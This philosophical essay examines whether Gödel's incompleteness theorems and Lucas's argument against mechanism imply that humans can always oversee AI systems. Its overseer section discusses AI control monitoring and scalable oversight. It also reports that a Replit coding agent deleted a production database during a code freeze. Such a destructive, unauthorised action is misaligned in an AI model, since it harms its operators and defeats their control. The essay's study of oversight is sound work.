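# Does the Gödelian argument against mechanism bear on whether humans can oversee machines?

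## Incompleteness, machines and the tasks of an overseer

In 1931 the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel published two theorems about the limits of what mathematicians can derive from a fixed set of axioms. Philosophers and scientists have used these incompleteness theorems to argue about what minds are, though neither theorem is about minds. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued that they refute mechanism, roughly the view that the human mind is a machine. The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), and in the *Foreword* (2012) to *A Computable Universe* he still took the theorems to provide "a strong case for human understanding being something essentially non-computable".

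Most of the debate has concerned the nature of the mind, but it may also bear on the supervision of artificial intelligence, because companies and governments rely on people to check what AI systems produce and to decide which systems to trust. If Lucas and Penrose were right, those people would have an ability that no AI system could acquire. How much that ability would help them depends on what Gödel proved and on what overseers have to do.

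### Formal systems and machines

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference precise enough that a mechanical procedure can list every theorem, meaning every statement that follows from the axioms by the rules. This precision also lets a computer, or a clerk with no mathematical insight, decide whether a given finite sequence of formulas is a proof in the system. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), a system for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its axioms state how addition and multiplication work and allow proof by induction: if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every natural number has it. PA has infinitely many induction axioms, one for each property its language can express, but checking whether a given formula is one of them is routine.

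A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is sound if everything it proves is true. An inconsistent system is useless, because in ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction. A sound system must be consistent, since a statement and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent system can prove falsehoods. For example, a system whose only axiom is "0 = 1" is consistent, because it cannot prove "0 ≠ 1" without further axioms about numbers, but it is unsound because its axiom is false.

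A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. It reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a finite table of instructions, with unlimited time and memory. A formal system and a machine that prints theorems are interchangeable because each can be converted into the other. To turn a system into a machine, we program the machine to run through all finite strings of symbols, shortest first, test whether each is a proof, and print the last line of every proof it finds. It eventually prints every theorem. To turn a machine into a system, we take the statements it prints as axioms and add the ordinary rules of logic. The theorems are then the printed statements and everything that follows from them. A trick due to the logician William Craig keeps the axioms checkable. It replaces a statement printed at step n with n copies of that statement joined by "and", so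 anyone can test whether something is an axiom by running the machine for n steps. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, the philosopher Peter Koellner (2018) describes the equivalence as a basic theorem that all parties to the debate accept.

Mechanism can be stated precisely as the claim that some Turing machine produces exactly the mathematical statements that an idealised human mind, one without limits on time, memory or attention, can prove. Koellner deliberately considers only mathematical output, leaving out creativity, moral judgment and falling in love.

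The same analysis applies to present AI systems, up to a point. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Ineliminable Anchor* that AI models and the monitors that check them run on digital computers, so a Turing machine could compute anything they compute. But a chatbot does not just list theorems. The full set of statements it would ever assert would very probably contain contradictions, and Gödel's theorems cover only consistent systems. They apply to an AI system once someone has picked out a consistent set of mathematical statements to count as its output.

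### The first incompleteness theorem

For any consistent formal system F that includes a modest amount of arithmetic, there is a statement in the language of F that F can neither prove nor refute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* also gives this version, which includes an improvement J. Barkley Rosser made in 1936. The condition about arithmetic is necessary, since there are complete systems for the arithmetic of addition alone and for Euclidean geometry.

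Gödel began by assigning a code number to every formula and every proof of F, much as a computer stores text as digits. Statements about proofs then become statements about numbers. "x is the code of a proof of the formula with code y" becomes an arithmetical relation between x and y. Since checking a proof is mechanical, F can prove or refute any single case of this relation by calculation.

The next move produces a sentence that refers to itself by a detour. For any property of numbers that F can express, there is a mechanical way to construct a sentence D such that F proves "D if and only if the code number of D has the property". Now choose the property of being the code of a formula that F does not prove. The construction gives the Gödel sentence of F, G for short, and F proves:

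G if and only if F does not prove G.

People often paraphrase G as "This sentence is not provable in F". The Stanford Encyclopedia entry advises some caution, because the equivalence guarantees only that G and the statement that G is not provable in F are true or false together, not that they mean the same thing. The proof needs only the equivalence.

Suppose F proved G. Some number would then code the proof, F could verify this by calculation, and so F would prove "F proves G". By the equivalence, F would also prove the negation of G, making F inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G. Because G is true exactly when F does not prove it, G is then true. To show that F does not refute G either, Gödel had to assume a little more than consistency, namely that F proves no false statement of the form "there is a number such that...". Rosser later found a different sentence for which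 consistency alone is enough.

The science writer Natalie Wolchover (2026) explains in *What Do Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?* that there will always be true mathematical statements that do not follow from the axioms. The theorem does not show that some truths are beyond all proof, though a reader can easily take it that way. G is unprovable in F, but adding G to F as a new axiom gives a larger system that proves G in one line. That system has its own Gödel sentence, and adding that one gives rise to another, without end.

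### Where the proof assumes consistency

Gödel's reasoning establishes only that *if F is consistent, then G is true*. The condition is easy to forget, but G is false if F is inconsistent, because an inconsistent system proves every statement, including G, and G is true only if F does not prove it. Someone who followed the proof but forgot the condition could therefore assert a false statement of arithmetic.

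Nor is the conditional something that only a human can see. Logicians write Con(F) for the arithmetical statement that F is consistent, which amounts to saying that no number codes a proof in F of some plain absurdity such as "0 = 1". The reasoning that leads from the consistency of F to the unprovability of G is elementary, and given slightly more arithmetic than the first theorem requires, F can reproduce it. So F itself proves:

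Con(F) → G.

If F also proved Con(F), it would prove G, which a consistent F does not prove. Therefore no consistent system with enough arithmetic proves its own consistency, which is the second incompleteness theorem. People may still have excellent grounds from outside F for believing Con(F). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a conclusive argument for consistency is available for many systems, and Koellner gives the example of PA, whose consistency is a theorem of the stronger system of second-order arithmetic. When a person asserts G and a machine that lists the theorems of F never does, the only difference between them is that the person accepts Con(F).

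Anyone who knows that a system is consistent can trust some of its theorems, though fewer than if they knew it was sound. If a consistent system F proves that no number has a certain property, and a calculation can test any given number for that property, then the theorem is true. If some number did have the property, F could prove that by calculation and would contradict itself. The claim that a program never reaches a forbidden state has this form, provided a computer can recognise the state when it occurs. But consistency does not guarantee the truth of theorems which say that something will eventually happen. If the negation of G is added to a consistent F as a new axiom, the enlarged system is still consistent, because F does not prove G. Yet it proves that a proof of G in F exists, which is false. A program that searched through the proofs of F for a proof of G would run forever, but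 the enlarged system proves that it stops. Lucas uses the same example of a system that is consistent but "unsound", although an earlier passage of the same paper treats every consistent system as proving only truths.

In a related result, Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single program can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether that program eventually stops on that input. This task is called the halting problem. Lucas (1996), in *Minds, Machines, and Gödel*, preferred to base the argument against mechanism on Gödel's theorem because Turing's theorem identifies something no computer can do but does not suggest that a human mind can do it.

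### What an overseer has to do

An overseer, human or machine, checks another system's outputs or certifies its behaviour. Overseeing can involve at least three tasks, and a logical result that bears on one may be irrelevant to the others.

An overseer's most familiar job is checking whether a single output, such as a proof, a piece of code or a report, is right. Checking a fully written-out formal proof is mechanical and always comes to an end. Other outputs are harder to check, and not always because they require more intelligence. Li and colleagues give the example of a reference in a paper's bibliography. The entry for an invented article can look as complete as the entry for a real one, so a checker who reads only the citing paper cannot tell them apart, however clever the checker is, but a search of the literature settles whether the article exists.

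Certifying a whole system in advance is a different task, because the claim covers everything the system would ever do. Con(F) is such a claim, since it concerns infinitely many possible proofs and inspecting a finite number of them cannot establish it. Another is the claim that a coding agent will never take a destructive action without permission. Li and colleagues cite a Replit coding agent that deleted a production database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. Even if someone had checked the agent's previous hundred actions and found them all acceptable, the next one could still have been the deletion.

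When an overseer and a machine disagree, whose judgment prevails depends partly on which is more likely to be right about the case and partly on who has authority, which accuracy does not settle. A Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for a false statement about refunds, and Li and colleagues conclude from the case that an institution is responsible for what its systems state. The airline would have been responsible even if the chatbot had been right far more often than its staff. Conversely, a law that gives a doctor the final signature on a diagnosis does not make the doctor's diagnosis more accurate than the machine's.

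All these jobs become harder as AI systems produce more work, including work their overseers could not have done themselves. Li and colleagues report Google's figure that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, which engineers then approve. Scalable oversight is the study of how a less capable overseer can supervise a more capable AI system. Researchers have proposed splitting a task into pieces small enough for a person to check, using AI systems to point out flaws in each other's work, and having two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, an idea related to interactive proofs in complexity theory. In AI control experiments, a weaker, trusted model and a limited number of human audits are used to monitor a stronger, untrusted model; Li and colleagues report that this improved safety. Researchers generally assume that the overseer is, or soon will be, the weaker party. They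 would welcome a permanent human advantage in recognising truth, because it would remain however capable machines became.

### From an extra truth to human oversight

The argument that would deliver this news has three steps:

1. For every machine there is a mathematical truth that humans can recognise and the machine cannot.
2. So human checking adds something that no machine can supply.
3. So humans can always oversee machines, and no machine can replace them as overseers.

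No author seems to have defended the whole chain in print. It is a reconstruction from claims that several writers have made separately, so it would be unfair to hold any one of them to all of it.

Lucas asserts only step 1. When he writes in the 1961 paper that "the mind always has the last word", he means that whenever a mechanist presents a particular machine as a model of the mind, a person can find a formula that the machine misses. This is not a claim about supervision, although it sounds like one. Lucas says explicitly that the dispute is over whether minds and machines are the same, and that which is superior is a separate question. In a 1990 restatement, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, he claims only that the mind is "one respect better and therefore different".

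*An implication of Gödel's incompleteness theorem* (2009) comes closer to step 2. It describes a future in which only machines remain and no human checks what they present as true, and it concludes that nothing would then be left to state results like Gödel's. Human checking matters to this argument, but the paper does not argue that it would keep the machines under control. The Christian Research Institute's *Who's Afraid of HAL?* does argue from Gödel and Turing that computers will not take over the world. It illustrates this with a chess position in which Deep Thought, the best chess computer of its day, captured a rook and lost. Most human players would have seen that a wall of pawns secured a draw. The mistake came from a weakness in that program, not from incompleteness, and a better program need not share it.

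Li and colleagues come nearest to step 3, but by a different argument. They start from Gödel's theorems and Turing's work on extending formal systems, and conclude that human judgment is an "ineliminable structural requirement" of AI systems that serve human purposes. They argue that a monitor restricted to a system's own records sometimes lacks the information it needs, as with the invented reference, and that the authority to set or revise a system's goals has to remain with people or institutions. A person restricted to the same records would lack the same information. Their conclusion therefore does not depend on humans seeing truths that machines cannot, and it would stand even if step 1 were false.

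Even if step 1 is true, step 2 is too strong on one natural reading. Every machine can miss some truth without there being one truth that all machines miss, just as every number has a larger one without there being a largest number. The machine that lists the theorems of F cannot prove the Gödel sentence of F, but a machine that has the sentence as an axiom proves it trivially. Lucas accepts this, but replies that it is irrelevant to whether any single machine could match the mind. That may be a fair reply in a debate about mechanism, but an organisation choosing its checkers can use more than one machine, and can replace them.

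The larger gap is between steps 2 and 3. Even if a human checker would contribute at least one truth that the machine lacks, nothing in the argument makes it a truth that matters to safety. A Gödel sentence states that no whole number has a certain complicated arithmetical property. If the engineers supervising the Replit agent had been able to write down and recognise a Gödel sentence for it, they would have learned a fact about numbers but nothing about the database. An advantage of this sort is also compatible with any degree of inferiority elsewhere. Lucas allows that machines are undoubtedly superior to human minds in some respects, and a person who sees one truth that the machine misses may miss many that it finds, including those on which a verdict of safe or unsafe depends. Step 3 also contains the word "always", which would require human overseers to have enough time, attention and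 information on every occasion. Actual reviewers have limited time, memory and attention, unlike the idealised mind of step 1.

Repairing the argument would require a further premise that connects the truths humans supposedly see with the questions overseers have to answer. The one place to look for it is in proofs about programs. If engineers use a formal system F to prove that a program never reaches a forbidden state, the value of their proof depends on whether F is consistent, and a consistent F cannot prove its own consistency, Con(F). An overseer who knew that F was consistent could rely on every theorem of this form. The connection is real but narrow, because the consistency of F doesn't settle whether the engineers described the program correctly and forbade the right states. It would also favour human overseers only if people could know that F is consistent in a way that no machine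 could, which is what Lucas's argument has to establish.

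## A human can always see a truth the machine misses: Lucas's argument

Eleven years before Lucas's paper, Alan Turing described and answered much the same argument in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He called it the mathematical objection to the idea that machines can think. Suppose we describe a second machine to a machine that answers yes-or-no questions, and ask whether the second machine will ever answer "Yes" to anything. If the second machine is related to the first in a certain fairly simple way, the first will answer wrongly or never answer. People who raise the objection conclude that machines have a disability that human minds do not share.

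Turing's short reply was that the theorem limits each particular machine, but nobody had proved that people have no such limit. He admitted that we feel superior when a machine gives an answer we know to be wrong, but he didn't think the feeling mattered much, because people often give wrong answers too and each success is a "petty triumph" over only one machine. A person who is cleverer than one machine may still be less clever than another.

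Lucas recalled in 1990 that he wrote his paper in the wake of Turing's, to show that minds are not Turing machines. The "petty triumph" objection did not trouble him, since he needed to beat only one machine at a time. But he still had to answer Turing's first point by showing that people can do what the machine cannot.

### The contest

Lucas presents the argument as a game. The mechanist has the first turn and must name one definite machine as a model of the mind. Lucas then points to something that the mind can do and the machine cannot. The mechanist may revise the machine, and Lucas may look for a fault in the new version. If the mechanist ever produces a machine that Lucas cannot fault, mechanism wins. Lucas's answer each time is the Gödel sentence of the machine's formal system, and he relies on four premises to show that it always succeeds:

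1. Every machine corresponds to a formal system.
2. A machine that models the mind must be consistent and must produce the truths of simple arithmetic.
3. A machine of this sort cannot produce its own Gödel sentence.
4. A person can see that the Gödel sentence is true.

Gödel proved the third. The other three have all met objections.

The first premise, which both sides of the debate accept, is that machines are equivalent to formal systems. Lucas allows the machine to make random choices, as long as it chooses among permitted moves. For example, it may pick any number to add to an equation, as long as it adds the same number to both sides.

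The premise is safe partly because Lucas uses the word "machine" narrowly. Turing had suggested that machines above some critical level of complexity might behave in new ways. Lucas replies that this may be so, but that something too complicated for anyone to understand, even in principle, through the operation of its parts would no longer be a machine for the purposes of the argument. Its builders would have created a mind, much as parents do. In *The Gödelian Argument* (2003), the text of a 1996 talk, Lucas repeats that people might one day make something of silicon with a mind of its own. Even if his argument succeeded completely, it would therefore not guarantee human overseers an advantage over everything engineers might build, only over whatever works as a Turing machine does, which includes any AI system that runs on an ordinary computer.

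The arithmetical half of the second premise is easy to accept. Lucas asks why anyone should believe that a machine represents a graduate if it cannot pass a school mathematics examination. The consistency requirement, which appears in both the second and fourth premises, is much harder to accept.

### Knowing that the machine is consistent

The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised the best-known objection to Lucas's argument before the paper appeared. To assert a machine's Gödel sentence, Lucas must know that the machine's system is consistent, and Gödel's proof does not establish this.

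Lucas describes how Putnam accused him of moving from "I can see that if the system is consistent, then G is true" to "if the system is consistent, then I can see that G is true". The second claim does not follow from the first. A guard can see that if the safe is locked, the money is secure. But even when the safe is locked, the guard may not be able to see that the money is secure, because the guard may not know whether the safe is locked.

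Lucas first replies that people do sometimes know that a system is consistent. When critics ask who says humans can know that arithmetic is consistent, Lucas answers, "Well, Gentzen for a start." The logician Gerhard Gentzen proved PA consistent by transfinite induction, which extends induction beyond the ordinary sequence of whole numbers and which PA cannot fully justify. Lucas grants that such a proof depends on its own wider principles being consistent, and that people can be wrong about such things. Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in Gottlob Frege's set theory, which Frege had believed sound.

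This is a good answer if the mechanist names PA. But a mechanist can name a stronger machine that also uses Gentzen's principles, and that machine will prove PA consistent too. An outside proof helps Lucas only when he has principles that the machine lacks. The machine that matters most to the debate proves everything Lucas can, so it would have all of his principles. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it isn't clear that people can step outside themselves, even though they may be able to step outside PA.

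His second reply, which he came to prefer, puts the burden on the mechanist. Lucas compares it to the two sets of examinations that Oxford students take. In the first, he asks the mechanist whether the machine is consistent. If the mechanist will not vouch for it, the machine fails, because an inconsistent machine would assert anything and could not represent a mind. If the mechanist does vouch for it, Lucas has the premise he needs, and the machine fails the second examination because it cannot prove its Gödel sentence. A single question, whether the machine proves its own Gödel sentence, can replace both examinations. If it does, it is inconsistent. If it does not, there is a statement it cannot prove, so it is consistent and the Gödel sentence is true.

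Lucas's argument depends on a fact he learns from his opponent. He asks whether the machine proves its Gödel sentence, which is true exactly when the machine does not prove it. A mechanist who answers "No, it does not prove it" has therefore in effect told him that the sentence is true, and anyone could draw that conclusion from the answer. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem*, points out that a suitable machine could output the same question and give the same reply as Lucas to either answer. Someone could also ask Lucas whether he can establish his own consistency.

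The mechanist may not know whether the machine is consistent, either. The logician Hao Wang objected that no procedure decides, for every system, whether it is consistent. Lucas replies that this does not stop us from telling in some cases, and that a mechanist who does not know has not done the necessary work. He may be right, but this shows at most that the mechanist has argued badly. Mechanism is the claim that some machine matches the mind, and such a machine could exist even if nobody could vouch for its consistency. An organisation that asks a developer to guarantee an AI system is in a similar position to Lucas. It may have good reason to rely on the guarantee, but it has not seen for itself that the system is sound.

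### A consistency question worth a million dollars

An example from Koellner's *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* shows how much may be involved in "seeing" that a system is consistent. Koellner adds one axiom, R, to PA. R is the Riemann hypothesis written as a statement of arithmetic. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. It was still open when Koellner wrote in 2018, and the Clay Institute had offered a million dollars for settling it.

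The usual statement of the hypothesis involves complex numbers, but the logician Georg Kreisel showed that it can take the form "no whole number has property P", where a calculation would reveal any exception. The mathematician Jeffrey Lagarias later found an especially simple version. Write Hₙ for the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. The Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when, for every whole number n from 1 upwards,

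the sum of the divisors of n ≤ Hₙ + e^(Hₙ) × ln(Hₙ).

For n = 6, the divisors 1, 2, 3 and 6 add up to 12, and the right-hand side is about 12.8. If the rule failed for some number, anyone could confirm it by calculating both sides to enough decimal places.

PA + R is consistent exactly when R is true. If R is false, some number breaks the rule. A calculation in PA shows this, so PA proves that R is false. Since PA + R also has R as an axiom, it contradicts itself. If R is true, then so are all the axioms of PA + R, because the axioms of PA are true as well. PA + R therefore proves only true statements and cannot contradict itself.

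Suppose the mechanist names the machine that lists the theorems of PA + R. According to the fourth premise, Lucas can see that its Gödel sentence is true. But that sentence is true only if PA + R is consistent, which requires the Riemann hypothesis to be true. In 2018 Lucas could not have seen that the Gödel sentence was true just by following Gödel's proof, because he would also have had to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in number theory.

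The problem is no longer open. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code for Lean, a computer system in which a small program checks every step of a proof. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof.

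So R is true, PA + R is consistent, and Lucas's answer to this machine would be correct. People learned this from a proof. Alpöge and Claude both contributed ideas to it, so human insight helped find it, but nobody could have read the 17 million lines in the day before the certification. The communities relied on the checkers' results and on the experts who had vetted the statement. A machine with the same proof has the same grounds for accepting that PA + R is consistent.

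A defender of Lucas might reply that the argument is about what a mind could do in principle, and that the Riemann hypothesis has turned out to be within reach. Koellner answers that the hypothesis was only an example. For any arithmetical statement S of the same form, PA + S is consistent exactly when S is true. A mind that could tell whether any system is consistent could therefore settle every statement of this form. These include every claim that a particular program never stops, and Turing proved that no machine can settle all of those correctly. Anyone who assumes that the mind has this ability has therefore already assumed that it is not a machine, and does not need Gödel's theorem to show it.

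### Mistakes and policies

Putnam also suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. People certainly do contradict themselves, and Gödel's theorem would not apply to an inconsistent machine.

Lucas answers that human inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies". He compares them to a machine's occasional malfunctions, not its normal operation. When people notice that they have contradicted themselves, they withdraw one of the two statements. An inconsistent machine would go on asserting both, and would assert anything else as well. Lucas also considers a machine that hides its contradictions by discarding whichever has the longer proof when it has proved both a statement and its negation. He rejects this as a model of the mind because the machine would accept a form of argument on one occasion and reject it on another merely to avoid a contradiction.

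The distinction fairly describes how people reason, and it refutes the crude suggestion that they are willing to say anything. But it shows only that people want and try to be consistent, which is less than the argument needs. Someone's principles may contain a contradiction too deep to have been noticed. Lucas acknowledges this, noting that naive set theory was part of common sense until it proved inconsistent. He says that if arithmetic also proved inconsistent, we would recast it and be back in our present position, with a system we believe, but cannot prove, to be consistent. That is a sensible policy for a mathematician, but someone who will correct an error when it appears may still be making one now. If Lucas's principles are inconsistent now, the Gödel sentence for those principles is false.

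A machine can follow the same policy. Lucas discusses a proposal by the logician Hartley Rogers for a machine that adopts unproved statements as axioms and drops them if they lead to a contradiction. He replies that if the machine does this by following rules, it has a Gödel sentence like any other machine. But that does not show that it must miss the sentence. Imagine a program that accepts every statement of the form "no number has this property", where a calculation can test each number, and withdraws the statement if it finds a counterexample. The program eventually withdraws every false statement of this form and keeps every true one. Gödel sentences have this form, so in the long run the program accepts the Gödel sentences of all consistent systems and rejects those of all inconsistent ones. At any given time it cannot tell which of the statements it accepts will last, but neither can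 Lucas's self-correcting reasoner. The program deals with only one form of statement, so it is not a model of the mind, but it shows that a machine that can withdraw statements need not miss its Gödel sentence. Krajewski reports that Putnam made a similar point about programs that revise their answers.

By 1990 Lucas had also argued that if mechanism survives only as the view that all minds are inconsistent machines, then mechanists have given up on reason and cannot argue rationally for their own position. Krajewski agrees that we are unlikely to be hopelessly inconsistent, but notes that ordinary mathematics carried on without difficulty when the paradoxes of set theory appeared. A hidden contradiction in a person's principles need not spoil the rest of their reasoning, just as a large program can contain bugs and still work well.

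Lucas took some comfort from his critics' disagreement about where he had gone wrong. Some say we may be consistent without knowing it, and others say we may not be consistent at all. Krajewski replies that the two criticisms work together, because we are either consistent or not, and the argument fails in both cases.

### A machine nobody can identify

So far the mechanist has always named a particular machine. In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf pointed out that mechanism could be true even if nobody could name the machine. Writing down a system's Gödel sentence requires an exact description of the system. People have such descriptions of PA and of other systems that logicians designed, but a system that matched all of a human mind's mathematical ability might be far too complicated for any human to understand. In that case Lucas could be a machine yet be unable to produce his own Gödel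 sentence, because he would not know which machine he was. Emil Post, one of the founders of mathematical logic, had reached a similar view by 1941. Krajewski reports that Post first wrote that people could always prove a theorem that a given machine does not. Post then decided that this does not show that people are not machines, only that they cannot construct a machine that does all the thinking they can.

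Lucas gives two answers. First, he says that a mechanist who presents a black box and will not describe its contents has said nothing worth refuting. He asks why anyone should believe that the box contains a machine and not a person. Second, he says he can get help with the calculation. The philosopher Michael Dummett suggested to him that all the world's mathematicians might help, and Lucas adds that computers could translate the machine's program into a more readable language. He argues that if he is a machine, he must be a definite one, and it must in principle be possible to find out which.

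The first answer is inadequate because Lucas claims to have refuted mechanism, so he must rule out even machines that nobody has described. It would be reasonable if the mechanist were asking people to accept a theory of how the mind works. The second answer deals with the length of the calculation but not with Putnam's problem. A team of helpers with a complete printout could compute the Gödel sentence, but they would still have to find out whether the system was consistent.

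Krajewski illustrates the possibility with a robot called Luke. In his example, people start a civilisation of robots on the moon and leave it to evolve. After many generations, a robot is born with exactly the same mathematical ability as Lucas. Nobody designed Luke, and his program is too intricate for anyone to analyse. Lucas could say that if Luke is consistent, then Luke's Gödel sentence is true, but he could not establish that Luke is consistent. Luke could say the same things about Lucas, and might well conclude that robots have an insight that humans lack.

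Present AI systems are like Luke in that their abilities come from training rather than from rules that someone wrote down. They differ from him in that their developers have the complete program. A computer could already construct a Gödel sentence for one of these systems, given a precise rule for deciding which of the system's outputs count as mathematical assertions. The sentence would be a very long statement about whole numbers, and the developers would not know whether it was true.

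### What Lucas cannot verify or assert

In *Lucas against Mechanism* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis asked what Lucas would have to be able to do to be right. Lewis defined a set of statements called Lucas arithmetic, which starts with the axioms of PA and ordinary logic and adds one rule. Under this rule, if a machine prints only theorems of Lucas arithmetic, the statement that those theorems are consistent is also a theorem. The rule never leads from truths to a falsehood, because a set of true statements is always consistent. So if PA is sound, every theorem of Lucas arithmetic is true.

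No machine produces exactly the theorems of Lucas arithmetic. If one did, the additional rule would apply to its output, and the statement that this output is consistent would be a theorem. The machine would then produce a statement of its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out for a consistent machine. So if Lucas can verify every theorem of Lucas arithmetic and accepts no false statements of arithmetic, he is not a machine.

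Up to this point Lewis has given Lucas a better argument than his own. But before Lucas can apply the rule to a machine, he must know that everything it will ever print is a theorem of Lucas arithmetic. That is usually a claim about infinitely many statements, and no mechanical test settles it in every case. Lucas can plainly verify some of these theorems, such as the consistency of PA, but a machine can also produce some of them. His argument requires that he can verify all of them, and nothing in it shows that he can. An overseer would need the same ability to rely on this method with an unfamiliar system.

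C. H. Whiteley objected in 1962 that Lucas has a similar limitation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Whiteley's example as "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself, so if he is consistent, he cannot assert it, which makes it true. Everyone else can see that it is true and say so without contradiction, and a computer could print it.

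Lucas wrote that a conscious being can deal with Gödelian questions because it can reflect on itself in a way that a machine cannot. Whiteley's sentence counts against this, because Lucas cannot consistently assert it however much he reflects. It also weakens the inference that a machine differs in kind from a mind because it cannot assert a truth that others can see. By the same reasoning, Lucas would differ in kind from his colleagues.

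Unlike a Gödel sentence, which is a statement about whole numbers, Whiteley's sentence is about a person and uses the English words "consistently assert", which are vague and may lead to paradoxes of their own. Lucas can fairly say that it does not identify any truth of arithmetic that he misses. But it illustrates how a sentence that refers to whoever is trying to assert it can create a blind spot for that speaker, human or machine.

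### A policy for answering every machine

Lucas's answers in the contest follow a recipe. A computer given a description of a machine can work out that machine's Gödel sentence without understanding anything about the machine. Krajewski proves that adopting such a recipe as a general policy makes even a consistent person inconsistent.

To see how this works, number all the possible machines 1, 2, 3 and so on. A policy takes the number n of a machine and gives an arithmetical statement, F(n), in reply. Krajewski asks three things of it:

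- A computer could carry out the policy.
- The policy gives a reply to every consistent machine. It may or may not reply to inconsistent ones.
- If machine n is consistent, it does not produce the statement F(n).

These are generous terms. The replies need not be Gödel sentences, and they need not even be true.

Since a computer can carry out the policy, some machine, numbered k, produces all the replies the policy would ever give and no others. If these replies were consistent with one another, machine k would be consistent, and the policy would have to reply to it with a statement F(k) that machine k does not produce. But machine k produces all of the policy's replies, including F(k), so the replies cannot be consistent with one another.

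When the replies are Gödel sentences, the policy will at some point lead Lucas to assert a false statement of arithmetic that a finite calculation can refute. No mechanical procedure can list all the consistent machines without including some inconsistent ones, so he will at some point reply to an inconsistent machine, whose Gödel sentence is false.

He could avoid this by replying only to machines that he has proved consistent. His replies would then be safe, but if he chose the machines by a mechanical method, he would miss some consistent ones, possibly including the machine that matches his own mind. To answer all the consistent machines and no others, he would need an ability that no machine has, which is what he set out to prove he has.

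Lucas chooses the remaining possibility, that he does not follow a recipe at all. He distinguishes an argument with an exact specification, which a machine could carry out, from a style of arguing that an intelligent person gets the hang of and adapts to each new case. If a mechanist keeps adding Gödel sentences to the machine in ever more elaborate ways, Lucas says, people will have to improvise, and he is confident that they can. He complains that mechanists will not believe in this ability unless he writes down a program for it, and that they will then say a machine could do it too.

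The complaint has some force. Krajewski's theorem does not show that the mind is a machine, as Krajewski himself says, and people may still have an ability that no program captures. But Lucas offered Gödel's theorem as a reason to believe in such an ability, and he now assumes the ability in order to defend his use of the theorem. Someone who doubted at the start that people can always outdo a machine still has no new reason to believe it.

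Organisations usually give human overseers written procedures, so that different reviewers reach the same verdict and others can check it. Suppose an office certified formal systems as consistent, using rules precise enough for a computer to follow. It would have to refuse some consistent systems or approve some inconsistent ones, whether people or computers applied the rules.

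## Gödel's disjunction and the idealised human mind

Ten years before Lucas's paper, Gödel gave a more cautious answer to the same question in his Gibbs Lecture to the American Mathematical Society, delivered at Brown University on 26 December 1951. He concluded that either no machine matches the human mind in mathematics, or some mathematical truths are beyond human proof, or both. Philosophers now call this Gödel's disjunction. Stern (2018), in *Proving that the Mind Is Not a Machine*, points out that it amounts to a conditional: if the mind is a machine, then there are statements the mind can neither prove nor refute. The disjunction holds whether or not mechanism is true.

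### What a system proves, what a mind can prove, and what is true

In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, Koellner sets out Gödel's reasoning using three sets of mathematical statements:

- F is the set of statements that a given formal system proves. The letter also stands for the system.
- K is the set of absolutely provable statements, meaning those that the idealised human mind can prove by any means, not only within one formal system.
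- T is the set of true statements.

Gödel called T mathematics in the objective sense and K mathematics in the subjective sense. Koellner assumes that the idealised mind makes no mistakes, so everything in K is also in T. Mechanism is then the claim that F and K are the same set for some formal system.

Gödel first claims, using no premise about minds, that every sound system fails to prove some truth. If F is sound, it is consistent, so Con(F) is true and belongs to T. By the second incompleteness theorem, F does not prove Con(F).

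Mathematicians can go beyond each familiar system, but this does not show that human mathematics exceeds every system. When a familiar system fails to prove its own consistency, mathematicians usually have a stronger one that does. Second-order arithmetic, which has axioms about sets of numbers, proves Con(PA). Third-order arithmetic adds sets of those sets and proves that second-order arithmetic is consistent, and the pattern continues up into set theory. If the idealised mind accepts all of these systems, K is larger than any one of them. But people designed these systems and had reasons to accept them. Some other system, which nobody designed, might still contain everything the mind can prove. Gödel warned his audience about this possibility. His theorem shows that no sound system contains all of T, but it does not show the same for K.

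His next claim is that if the mind can prove that F is sound, then K is larger than F. A mind that knows F is sound can accept any theorem of F after checking its proof, so K contains everything in F. It can also infer that F is consistent, so K contains Con(F), which is not in F. Gödel concluded that people contradict themselves if they say both that they perceive every axiom and rule on some definite list to be correct and that the list contains all of mathematics.

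Koellner argues that Lucas's argument and Penrose's early ones are versions of this claim. In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose concludes that mathematicians do not use "a knowably sound algorithm" to find out what is true. This follows from Gödel's theorem, at least for the idealised mathematician, but mathematicians might still use a sound algorithm that they cannot know to be sound.

Suppose that some system F* proves exactly the statements in K, the set of statements the mind can prove. Since everything in K is true, F* is sound, so Con(F*) is a truth that F* does not prove. The mind cannot prove Con(F*) either, because it proves only what F* proves, and it cannot refute Con(F*), because it proves only truths. Con(F*) is therefore absolutely undecidable. So either no such system F* exists, or some truths are absolutely undecidable. Gödel noted that both could hold, since a mind that no machine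 matches might still fail to prove some truths.

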